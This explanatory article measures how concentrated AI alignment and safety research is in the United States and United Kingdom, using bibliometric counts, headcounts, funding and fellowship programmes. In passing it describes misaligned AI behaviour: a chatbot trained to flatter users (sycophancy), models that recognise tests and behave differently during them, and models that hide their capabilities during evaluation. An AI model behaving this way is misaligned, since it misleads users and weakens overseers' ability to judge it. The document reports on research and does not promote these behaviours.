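# Geographic concentration of AI alignment research in the United States and United Kingdom

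## What alignment research is and how it is assigned to a country

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers or users intend. The field took shape largely in the United States and the United Kingdom. Many of its researchers, employers and funders are still based in or near San Francisco or London, though researchers in China, Singapore and elsewhere now publish on many of the same problems. The concentration matters because people who train together, hire from one another and read the same papers may all miss the same danger. Having researchers in other countries reduces that risk only if they work differently.

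Measuring geographic concentration requires deciding which papers count as alignment research and which country to credit for each. People who compile country rankings make these decisions in quite different ways.

### Alignment, AI safety and frontier safety

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying an AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". It adds that current work mostly concerns behaviour, and warns that other authors define the term differently.

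Sycophancy is a typical alignment problem. Suppose a company trains a chatbot by rewarding the answers that users rate highly. Users tend to like agreement, so the chatbot learns to agree, even with a person who is badly wrong or planning something harmful. Nobody has attacked the system, and it may be capable of giving a better answer, but training has taught it to seek approval when the developer wanted it to be useful. Whose intentions count is an open question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that "misalignment" can refer to a conflict with the wishes of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

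AI safety research is a broader category than alignment research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that publishes data on scientific output, uses a definition of AI safety that it can apply to very large numbers of articles. It counts research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, once people use them in the real world. This includes work on alignment, robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, explainability, and bias. A bank's credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates against some applicants is a safety problem under this definition, even though it involves no chatbot or advanced model.

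Frontier safety research deals with severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. *The State of AI Safety in China*, a 2024 report by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, counts Chinese papers in this category and also includes work on specialised systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering. One problem frontier safety researchers work on is how to tell, before release, whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. They can run an uplift study, in which some participants attempt a related but harmless task with the model and others attempt it with only an internet connection. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

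The three categories nest, except for work on small models. Frontier safety is part of AI safety, and Concordia AI treats alignment as one research direction within frontier safety, alongside robustness, monitoring and what it calls systemic safety (wider hazards such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse). A sycophantic chatbot therefore falls in all three categories if it runs on a large model. The bioweapons test belongs to frontier safety but arguably not to alignment, since a model that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants. The credit-scoring system belongs only to AI safety. Concordia AI excluded papers on small models to keep its dataset clear-cut, and acknowledges that it lost many safety-relevant papers by doing so. ETO may therefore count an alignment experiment on a small model that Concordia AI leaves out.

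Labels within the categories also vary. Concordia AI classifies the removal of dangerous knowledge as alignment but interpretability as monitoring, though many researchers would call both alignment. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so Concordia AI also has to decide which security topics to include. It excludes topics such as protecting a model's files from theft, but includes those that bear on frontier risk, such as the use of a model to carry out cyberattacks.

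ETO used a classifier to apply its written definition and count articles. Staff labeled articles by hand, then built simple rules, many of them keyword searches, and kept those whose predictions were right at least 74 percent of the time. They used the rules to assign approximate labels to a much larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on the result. ETO calls the resulting numbers estimates, which seems right. The definition also leaves out research agendas, and articles whose main contribution is to reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. Some of the more conceptual alignment work is of this kind, so the count may miss part of what the older American and British groups produce.

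### The main families of method

Six families of method recur across these categories. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until the second model scores its answers highly. The method's weak point is that people sometimes prefer the wrong answer, which is one source of sycophancy.

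Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers try to find which patterns in those numbers correspond to which concepts. They also alter patterns to see how the model's answer changes. One hope is to detect when a model gives a false answer even though its internal state represents the true one.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, a related practice, people search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Companies rely on the results when deciding whether to release a model, but Bengio and colleagues find that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it was.

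Alignment research also covers the oversight of models stronger than their overseers, which researchers often call scalable oversight. A person may be unable to check a very long proof or a large body of code, so researchers look for ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system, for instance by having one AI point out flaws in another's answer. Casper and Mindermann observe that developers already use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, so someone also has to verify the AI overseer.

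Other researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They can filter weapons-related text out of the training data, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" the knowledge. Someone may later train it back in, especially with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Casper and Mindermann regard filtered training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

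Research on the mathematical theory of agents does not require an AI model. Theorists define an idealised decision-maker and prove what it would do. For example, they study the assumptions under which an agent that maximises a numerical goal would let a person switch it off. The proofs hold for the idealised agent, but researchers disagree about how far they apply to language models.

Research groups can differ in topic, method, or assumptions. Two groups differ in topic if one works on biased credit scores and the other on biological weapons. They differ in method if one looks for deception by questioning a model and the other by examining its internal states. They differ in assumptions if one assumes that a model might deliberately hide what it can do during a test and the other assumes it won't.

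A group in Shanghai and a group in London could easily study different topics with the same method, such as writing test questions and scoring a dozen models on them. Surveys of the field do not always separate topic from method. The *Methodology* of one survey, which covers safety work from November 2024 to November 2025, sorts papers into "research agendas" based on similar methods, similar aims, or shared leaders and collaborators. That is a sensible way to describe a messy field, but a count of agendas by country would reflect who works together as well as which methods they use.

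### Four ways to place research on a map

The usual way to give a paper a country is to look at where its authors' institutions are, a procedure known as an affiliation count. ETO's *Documentation* illustrates the rule with an imaginary Jane Smith. The articles that Smith publishes from the University of Texas count for the United States. If Smith moves to the University of Tokyo, later articles count for Japan, even if Smith grew up in Chicago, and the earlier ones stay American. (In the notes to its country tables ETO mentions missing "author nationality", which is misleading, since it records the location of the employer.)

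Affiliation counts are popular because papers print affiliations, so an analyst can process thousands of them automatically. However, the counts cover only what is in the database. ETO has trouble obtaining Chinese-language data, so it includes only articles with an English title or abstract, which lowers China's numbers. It also cannot count research that companies or armies never publish. This probably lowers the numbers for any country with large private laboratories, though nobody outside those laboratories can say by how much.

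The rule is also hard to apply to multinational companies. Concordia AI lists a team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, among the key Chinese safety groups. It leaves ByteDance off its chart of the groups' locations, however, because the researchers who did the relevant work were based in the United States. The same list includes Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. Whether either group's work counts as Chinese depends on whether research is classified by the company's ownership, the laboratory's location or the people who did it.

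Nationality is a second basis, and it suits questions about people, such as where a field's researchers come from and perhaps where some of them might return. Papers don't list their authors' nationalities, so an analyst has to collect CVs, use the country of a first degree as a stand-in, or guess from surnames, which can't distinguish a Chinese citizen from an American of Chinese descent. Descriptions are often loose here also. Concordia AI collected papers with "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", a phrase that on its own could mean citizens of China or people who work there.

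A count by place of residence assigns research to the countries where its authors live. For most academics, this is the same country as their institution, but it can differ for remote employees, visiting scholars and the staff of firms with offices on several continents. Residence is probably the best guide to who meets whom in a hub, meaning a city or group of nearby cities with many safety researchers, employers and funders. However, it is hard to establish for more than a few hundred people at a time.

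The last basis for assigning research to a country is the source of its funding. *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (2023) uses the grants that scientists disclose in their papers' acknowledgements to study how far countries depend on one another's funding. Large studies like this became practical once Web of Science, a major index of scholarly papers, recorded acknowledgements as well as affiliations. A funding count helps identify who could halt a line of work by withdrawing support. However, it would miss a good deal of the alignment research done inside companies, because a company that pays its own researchers has no grant to acknowledge.

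### Counting a paper that belongs to several countries

The analyst must also decide how to count a paper with authors in more than one country. Full counting gives each country one credit for the paper, while fractional counting divides a single credit among them.

Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, describe dividing a paper's credit equally among its authors, their listed addresses, their organisations or their countries. With equal shares per author, a country that supplies *k* of a paper's *n* authors receives *k*/*n* of the credit. The choice of method matters most when the authors are unevenly spread across organisations or countries. In Waltman and van Eck's example, a paper has nine authors at one organisation and one at another. Equal shares per organisation give each organisation half the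 credit, while equal shares per author give them 0.9 and 0.1. Waltman and van Eck think the per-author split is more likely to reflect who did the work.

*Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970–2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) identifies 32 distinct methods. It also cites an earlier check of 99 studies, which found that the choice of method could affect the results of about two thirds of them.

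An invented paper with three authors shows how much the country a paper is assigned to depends on these rules. The first author was born in China, holds a Chinese passport and works at a university in Berkeley, California. The second is a British citizen at an institute in London, and the third is a Chinese citizen at a university in Beijing. Each lives near work, and an American foundation paid for the whole project.

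| Basis | Full counting | Fractional counting, equal shares per author |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' institutions | US 1, UK 1, China 1 | US 1/3, UK 1/3, China 1/3 |
| Nationality | UK 1, China 1 | UK 1/3, China 2/3 |
| Place of residence | US 1, UK 1, China 1 | US 1/3, UK 1/3, China 1/3 |
| Source of money | US 1 | US 1 |

Depending on the row, the paper is wholly American, one-third American or not American at all. The last row ignores the number of authors because the paper has a single funder. Small changes in the authors' circumstances also shift the credit. If the Berkeley researcher becomes an American citizen and gives up the Chinese passport, each country gets a third in the fractional count by nationality, while a count by country of birth would not change. If the London author turns out to be a remote employee of the Berkeley university with no British affiliation, the institutional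 count becomes two-thirds American and one-third Chinese, but the United Kingdom keeps its third in the count by residence.

If we add a second paper, by three people who all work at the same Berkeley university, full counting by institution gives the United States two credits and the United Kingdom and China one each, for a total of four credits for two papers. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records the standard complaint against full counting, which is that the countries' totals add up to more than the number of papers in the world. Fractional counting gives the United States 4/3 and the other two countries 1/3 each, which adds up to two. The American share of the credits is therefore half under full counting and two thirds under fractional counting.

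Full counting makes a field look more evenly spread whenever the leading country publishes more on its own than the others do. It is useful for showing how many papers a country contributed to, but fractional counting is the better measure of concentration because its shares sum to the whole. ETO reports a third figure, the percentage of all articles with at least one author in a given country. For the two invented papers, that would be 100 percent for the United States and 50 percent each for the United Kingdom and China. Adding these percentages together counts every international collaboration more than once.

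## How much of the research is American or British

ETO publishes the broadest count of AI safety research by country. It found that from 2019 to 2024, authors at American institutions contributed to 11,829 English-language articles, or 21 percent of the AI safety articles in its database. Authors in China contributed to 12 percent and authors in the United Kingdom to 4 percent, slightly fewer than in Germany. American and British institutions therefore contributed to somewhat less than a quarter of the articles, since adding their shares counts the articles they wrote together twice.

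| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | outside the top ten |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 100 |
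| Japan | 931 | 130% | outside the top ten |

The last column covers the most-cited tenth of each year's articles. The United States has a share in 30 percent of these, China in 16 percent and the United Kingdom in 6 percent. The United States leads mostly because it publishes more articles. About 14 percent of both American and Chinese articles reach the top tenth, compared with 19 percent of Australian articles and 4 percent of Indian ones. American articles average more citations than Chinese ones, 48 compared with 36, probably because a small number of very well-known papers raise the average. Google's 363 articles average almost 200 citations.

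Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh published the most articles of any institution (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), both in Beijing. The rest of the top ten are six American institutions and the Technical University of Munich. Tsinghua ranks first in the list that counts only highly cited articles. No British institution appears in either list, which may be partly due to how ETO assigns countries. It takes an organisation's country from a public register where it can, so an author who works in London but gives only "Google" as an address may count as American.

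### Why ETO's American share keeps falling

*The state of global AI safety research* (2024), an ETO post on articles from 2017 to 2022, put the American share at 40 percent. Its successor, *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025), covered 2018 to 2023 and put it at 30 percent. Changes in ETO's data probably explain much of the apparent halving within a couple of years, from 40 percent to the latest 21 percent.

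The shift in dates can't explain the drop in American articles. Thirty percent of the roughly 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, were American. The newer period replaces 2018 with 2024. Since American output grew by 66 percent from 2019 to 2024, there should be more American articles from 2024 than from 2018, and the total should have risen, but it fell to 11,829.

In between, ETO rebuilt its records of which authors work where. The rebuild, which ETO describes in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, added more than 3.5 million country affiliations across its whole database of 280 million articles. It also lowered some publication counts by correcting errors. At the same time, ETO stopped using Web of Science, which removed about 7 percent of its articles, but it found the loss was fairly even across regions and fields.

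Missing addresses also distort the percentages. ETO counts articles in the worldwide total even when it has no record of the authors' institutions, which lowers every country's share. Between the two posts, the worldwide total rose by about 15,000 articles. Going by the published percentages, American articles rose by only about 1,500, Chinese ones by 1,800 and European ones by 2,400. That leaves more than 9,000 articles, which seems far too many for other countries to have written.

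The current table has a similar gap. The ten leading countries account for at most 57 percent of articles. For other countries to account for the rest, at least 26 of them would each have to publish as much as Japan. It's much more likely that a large part of the remainder has no recorded address, in which case the American share of articles with a known origin is well above 21 percent. The highly cited articles suggest the same. China's share of them fell from 20 to 18 to 16 percent over the three releases, even though Chinese output was growing much faster than American output.

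Trends are safer to judge within one release, where ETO applied the same rules to every country. Chinese output grew by 365 percent from 2019 to 2024 and American output by 66 percent. If both grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 2,500 articles in 2024 and China about 2,100. These estimates are rough because ETO warns that its two most recent years may be materially incomplete. On this definition, China has nearly caught up in annual output, though it started from a low base. Safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers between 2017 and 2021 but only 1 percent of Chinese ones, according to ETO figures reported by the news site Semafor. India's growth rate is the highest in the table, also presumably from a small base, and Indian articles average only 13 citations.

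### What the broad count takes in

ETO's list of leading companies shows how broad its category is. Google, Microsoft and IBM are at the top. Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts, is eighth with 93 articles, while Anthropic and OpenAI are not in the top ten. The prominent research clusters that ETO identified in 2024 included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. A university department can contribute to any of these without studying whether an advanced system might resist correction.

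The boundaries of the category are also unclear. ETO checked its classifier against articles that staff had labelled by hand. Staff had also marked about 73 percent of the articles the classifier marked as AI safety, and the classifier found about 80 percent of those staff had marked. For comparison, two people who independently labelled the same 256 articles agreed on only 75 percent of them. Errors like these would distort the ranking of countries only if they affected some countries more than others.

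The English-only rule affects some countries more than others. The main loss is work in journals published in China, which ETO once covered better and can no longer access. This probably matters more for applied engineering or policy than for research on language models, which Chinese groups often send to international conferences.

Other broad counts rank the countries differently, mostly because they define AI safety differently. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), produced in Beijing under the computer scientist Yi Zeng, searched the computer science bibliography DBLP. It counted 9,521 publications from China and 9,319 from the United States, or about 29 and 28 percent of the total for 40 countries. Germany had 1,816 and the United Kingdom 1,772. The index includes privacy and data security as a main topic of AI safety, whereas ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine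 learning. If Chinese researchers are especially active in security, that choice alone could explain much of the difference between the two counts, but nobody has published a comparison that would settle this.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts papers on "responsible AI", which covers safety and security, fairness, privacy and explainability, at six AI conferences. China contributed to 812 of the 1,521 papers in 2025 and the United States to 394. A year earlier the United States had 788 and China 322. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. That lead helps explain why China moved ahead, but not as well why the change was so fast. American researchers would have had to halve their output in a year when the total rose by 19 percent. A change in how the affiliations were collected seems at least as likely, and the swing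 is weak evidence until there is a third year of data. The United States is still ahead for 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

The American lead is much larger in bias research. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, collected 692 papers on AI bias, which ETO counts as AI safety, and found that 48.7 percent had a first author from the United States. They also calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.78 for first-authored papers across 52 countries, where 0 means every country publishes the same amount and a value close to 1 means a single country publishes nearly everything.

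National shares varied by topic within that set. China accounted for 19 percent of the contributions on language models but under 2 percent of those on general methods for measuring and reducing bias, which researchers in other areas borrow. American authors accounted for more than half of the work on these methods. A worldwide total for "AI safety" does not show differences of this size.

### The effective number of countries

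The effective number of countries puts the concentration into a single figure. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the countries' shares of the output, it is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

The figure would be 10 if ten countries had equal shares and 1 if one country produced all the research. Squaring the shares gives more weight to large ones, so a field with one very large producer and nine small ones scores close to 1.

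The ten largest producing countries in ETO's data have 31,796 credits in total. The United States has 37.2% of these, China 21.3%, Germany 8.1% and the United Kingdom 7.8%. The squares of all ten shares add up to 0.209, so output is as concentrated as if 4.8 countries (1 divided by 0.209) had produced equal amounts. For highly cited articles, the equivalent number is 4.2.

The sum leaves out every country below tenth place. Including them would raise the result, perhaps by a lot, depending on how many of the articles without an address come from countries that publish little. The sum also uses full counting, which can make a field look more evenly spread than it is.

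The result doesn't depend on which countries are at the top, either. The same calculation for the ten largest producers in the *Global Index for AI Safety* gives 4.1. This indicates more concentration than ETO's figure but not more American dominance, since China is slightly ahead of the United States in the index.

The formula also treats all countries as equally separate, although researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom often work together. In the bias papers that Shrestha and colleagues studied, the two countries shared 29 papers, more than any other pair, while the United States and China shared 13. If we treat the United States and the United Kingdom as one unit, ETO's figure drops from 4.8 to 3.8. Whether they should count as one unit depends on how similarly their researchers think, which a count of papers can't establish. The figure also doesn't reflect clustering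 within a country, so a field would score the same whether its American members were all in Berkeley or spread across all fifty states.

### Counting the specialists

Many of the people who wrote ETO's articles probably wouldn't call themselves alignment researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences. It describes two literatures, one on deceptive or very capable systems and the other on present harms and social bias, with few papers in between. Their homophily, the tendency to link with one's own side, was 83 percent. ETO combines both literatures, so its total wouldn't show whether a country was strong in one and nearly absent from the other.

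One way to isolate the narrower group is to count papers by the terms they use. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) covers 608 documents from Scopus, a large index of scholarly work, that have "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 37 percent had American authors and 19 percent had British authors, compared with 9 percent for Germany and 8 percent for China. Seven of the twenty most productive institutions were British, including Oxford, which tied for first place.

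Filtering papers by label is imprecise. A paper from Beijing on making chatbots refuse dangerous requests won't match the search if its authors describe it as work on robustness or trustworthiness. The sample is also small enough for one person to affect the rankings. The University of Louisville ties with Oxford for first place at 25 documents, and Roman Yampolskiy, who works at Louisville, is an author of 25 documents in the set. The effective number of countries for the ten largest producers is 4.8, the same as ETO's, although here the United Kingdom is second and China fourth.

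A headcount better measures how many people work on the subject full time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists about 70 organisations in technical AI safety and estimates how many full-time equivalents each has. The active organisations have 604 in total, roughly double McAleese's 2022 estimate of 300. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has the most, at 50. Anthropic has 40, METR (a Californian non-profit that measures what models can do) has 31 and Google DeepMind has 30.

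The list doesn't give countries, but most of the organisations have a known head office or university. Based on those locations, about 58 percent of the 604 belong to American organisations and 24 percent to British ones. Organisations in Canada, China, the Czech Republic and Switzerland together have 5 to 6 percent. The remaining 13 percent belong to groups that work remotely or have no obvious base. Google DeepMind counts as British here because it is based in London, though some of its safety researchers work in California. If all of them counted as American, the British share would fall to 19 percent. Excluding the groups without a clear base, the effective number of countries is 1.9.

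That figure is far lower than ETO's, partly because of how McAleese compiled the list. McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, Gemini Deep Research, then estimated their size from their websites. This method probably favours groups that have an English website and describe themselves as working on AI safety. The only Chinese entry on the technical list is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 people. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, second and third in ETO's ranking, have no entry, and neither does the team at Microsoft Research Asia that Concordia AI includes among the key Chinese groups. The British state institute is on the list, but those of Japan, South Korea and Singapore are not. A separate list of about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy covers China better, with four organisations and about 35 people.

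McAleese's list also omits many university researchers. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group at Berkeley, pointed out in reply to McAleese that many academics work on safety without belonging to an organisation labelled as AI safety. The same commenter noted that Chinese groups were missing and put the center's technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 in the list. McAleese agreed that the figure measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. It excludes people who split their time between safety and ordinary language-model research.

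A 2026 count suggests how many people this leaves out. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety in a fairly narrow sense, with fairness, explainability and factual reliability in separate categories. It also searched each paper for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The search found such a name in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026.

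Roughly five in six of the newest papers come from people with no detectable tie to the specialist organisations. The true proportion is a little lower, because the search missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations. The count sorts papers by organisation, not country, so it doesn't show where all these other authors work. Many could well be in China, since Chinese authors publish many responsible-AI papers at similar conferences, but this is a guess.

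Counts of conference papers have the opposite bias to headcounts because they miss a good deal of specialist work, much of which appears as preprints, technical reports and blog posts. The 2026 count included only nine papers on AI control, research on using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, although several organisations on McAleese's list work on the subject. Safety staff at AI companies are even harder to count. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated their number and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

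### Why Britain's share varies, and which claims of dominance hold

The British share varies far more than the American one in relative terms. It rises from 4 percent to 24 percent as the definition narrows.

| What is counted | Source | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI safety, broadly defined, 2019–2024 | ETO | 21% | 4% | 12% |
| The most-cited tenth of those articles | ETO | 30% | 6% | 16% |
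| Publications in a computer science bibliography, to 2024 | *Global Index for AI Safety* | 28% | 5% | 29% |
| Responsible-AI papers at six conferences, 2025 | Stanford HAI | 26% | 7% | 53% |
| Papers on AI bias | Shrestha and colleagues | 56% | 11% | 9% |
| Documents that use the label "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Azmi and colleagues | 37% | 19% | 8% |
| Full-time staff of technical safety organisations, 2025 | McAleese | 58% | 24% | 2% |

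In the broad counts, a country's share depends largely on how many machine learning researchers it has, because any of them may write a paper on robustness or explainability. The United Kingdom has far fewer than the United States or China, so its share is close to Germany's. The narrow counts are small enough for a few institutions to change the result. The AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind employ 80 of the roughly 143 British staff in McAleese's list. Even if each of those 80 people published several papers a year, Britain's share of ETO's 56,000 articles would barely change. Some of their work, such as testing a model before its release, may not lead to an article at all. British researchers also seem more willing than others to label their papers "AI safety", which raises their share in a search for that phrase.

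Good evidence supports the strongest claim of dominance, that most people who work full time on alignment at specialist organisations are in the United States and the United Kingdom. The two countries have about 82 percent of the staff on McAleese's list. Their share would still be above 60 percent if the list had missed 200 full-time researchers in China and other countries.

Americans and Britons write less than half of the world's research on AI safety, broadly defined. Their combined share is at most 25 percent in ETO's data and about a third in the *Global Index for AI Safety*. Excluding articles without an address and every country outside the top ten raises their share of ETO's credits to only 45 percent. The United States is the largest producer in ETO's count, but it is level with China in the index and may have fallen behind at the main conferences in 2025. Britain is a clear second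 only in counts limited to specialists, to papers with the "AI safety" label or to research on bias.

Papers on alignment proper fall between these cases, and they matter most in judging whether researchers might share a blind spot. Nobody has yet sorted the 2,328 conference papers by country, so the claim that alignment research is overwhelmingly American and British is based on a list of organisations whose members write a shrinking minority of the papers.

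## Why the work gathered in two countries and how its methods spread abroad

Most specialist safety organisations are American or British because the first research groups, the leading AI companies and the main donors settled near San Francisco, Oxford and London, and later organisations opened close to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first groups to study how people could control very capable AI, began in Georgia in 2000 under another name and later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, moved there from New York, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) grew out of it. The moves brought the institute and GiveWell closer to donors who had made their money in technology. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and several of its researchers left to found Anthropic there in 2021.

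In Britain, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The university closed it in 2024, and by then many of its former researchers worked at other safety organisations. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and stayed there after Google bought it. The British government became involved later. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them.

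Donors shaped the field early because it was so small. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving at first paid mostly for training and new research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by students linked to Stanford. The project became MATS, a research fellowship that now takes 120 people at a time.

### Money and access to models

American philanthropy still draws researchers to Berkeley, including some from the British government. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and two members of its alignment team joined researchers from the non-profit Timaeus to launch Sequent, now called Resolution. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, to alignment. The launch post, *Sequent scale and automation*, describes a large office in Berkeley, some remote staff in London, Melbourne and elsewhere,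 and a target of 40 to 80 people within two years. With 80 people, Resolution would be bigger than any organisation on McAleese's 2025 list.

Coefficient Giving then promised Resolution up to $160 million. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the rest depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Its chief executive, quoted in Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), called it the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety. The full sum is worth about £120 million, more than four times the £27 million in the Alignment Project, a worldwide research fund that Irving's team ran from London.

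In November 2025, Coefficient Giving also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It pays for part of the London hub too. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended £817,200 for a London training programme, according to its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Resolution's staff expect far more American money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market flotation.

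UK AISI is the main British counterweight. The New York Times puts its staff at about 100 and its government backing at £360 million, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year. The British figure seems to cover several years, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The institute attracts Americans to London, among them Xander Davies, who leads its red team. It has also expanded to California. In 2024, it said in *Announcing our San Francisco office* that the office would help it hire, work with its American counterpart and meet other researchers. It had just over 30 technical staff in London at the time, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*.

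American companies control unreleased models, and money can't buy access to them. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute has no legal right to such access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days.

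Other decisions in Washington had already shown how easily access could be lost. An export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another model, Fable, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. In July, as the models were being restored, it was still unclear when allied countries would get them, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* adds that the companies now need government approval for their lists of early-access partners. Safety researchers employed by these companies usually avoid the problem, but a researcher in London, let alone one in a country without an institute, depends on a company's goodwill and on American policy.

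### Fellowships, offices and visas

Newcomers mostly enter the field through short training programmes, and the largest are in the same cities. The summer 2026 round of MATS paired 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, most of them in Berkeley and the rest mainly in London, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. About 2,200 people applied. MATS is moving to three rounds a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. ARENA, the London programme that Open Philanthropy funded, teaches engineering skills for alignment research. Its May–June round received 571 applications, and 27 people began it and 26 finished, according to Scriven's *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* (2026). Both programmes therefore took about one applicant in twenty. A third programme, Pivotal, takes about 25 people for nine weeks in London, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open*.

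| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Places per round, 2026 | MATS: 120 (some in London) | ARENA: 27; Pivotal: about 25 |
| Private grants to local groups | Resolution: up to $160m; Redwood Research: $36m | ARENA: £817,200 |
| Government testing body | About $10m in 2026 | £360m in total; about 100 staff |

These programmes supply staff to local employers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that 446 people have taken part in four years, that about 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10 percent have co-founded an organisation in the field. In a 2025 MATS survey of alumni, skill was the benefit named most often, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV, professional contacts and a mentor's reference together had 75. The survey was voluntary and probably overrepresents successful alumni, but the answers are consistent with employers in the field relying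 on personal recommendations.

Shared offices help people make those contacts. LASR Labs, another research programme, shares a co-working space called the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) with ARENA, Pivotal and the testing company Apollo Research, according to *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open*. ARENA's participants rated the value of working there at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they had learned most about the field over lunch and dinner. Two entered hiring processes because they were in the building, though four complained that it had become too crowded to concentrate in.

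Marius Hobbhahn's career shows how closely these organisations are connected. Hobbhahn took part in MATS, co-founded Apollo Research and now mentors MATS fellows. In June 2026 Hobbhahn also lectured to ARENA's participants and advised them on finding a job. According to *ARENA 7.0 Call for Applicants*, ARENA's alumni have gone on to MATS, Apollo and UK AISI.

Visa rules matter because roughly half of MATS fellows are international. MATS provides J-1 visas for temporary exchange visitors, who must take part full time. It offers London as a fallback to people who can't get an American visa, so the rules shift some of them from one hub to the other. But MATS gives no visa support for London, so an applicant who needs help to enter both countries may have to work remotely, which it allows case by case. MATS doesn't report how many people it loses to visa problems, or their nationalities, so the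 effect on the field's make-up is hard to judge.

### How methods travel

ARENA's curriculum shows what many newcomers learn. After an optional week on neural networks, participants spend a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, then do a project. Organisers elsewhere reuse the material. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes how a Finnish group trained 12 people in a six-week bootcamp and spent five of those weeks teaching the ARENA curriculum remotely.

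ARENA's participants learn Inspect, UK AISI's free software for testing models, during the evaluations week. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. MATS mentors who work on AI control list experience with it as useful. Shared software makes it easier for a laboratory to check results from another country. It probably also steers people towards questions they can turn into a set of scored tasks.

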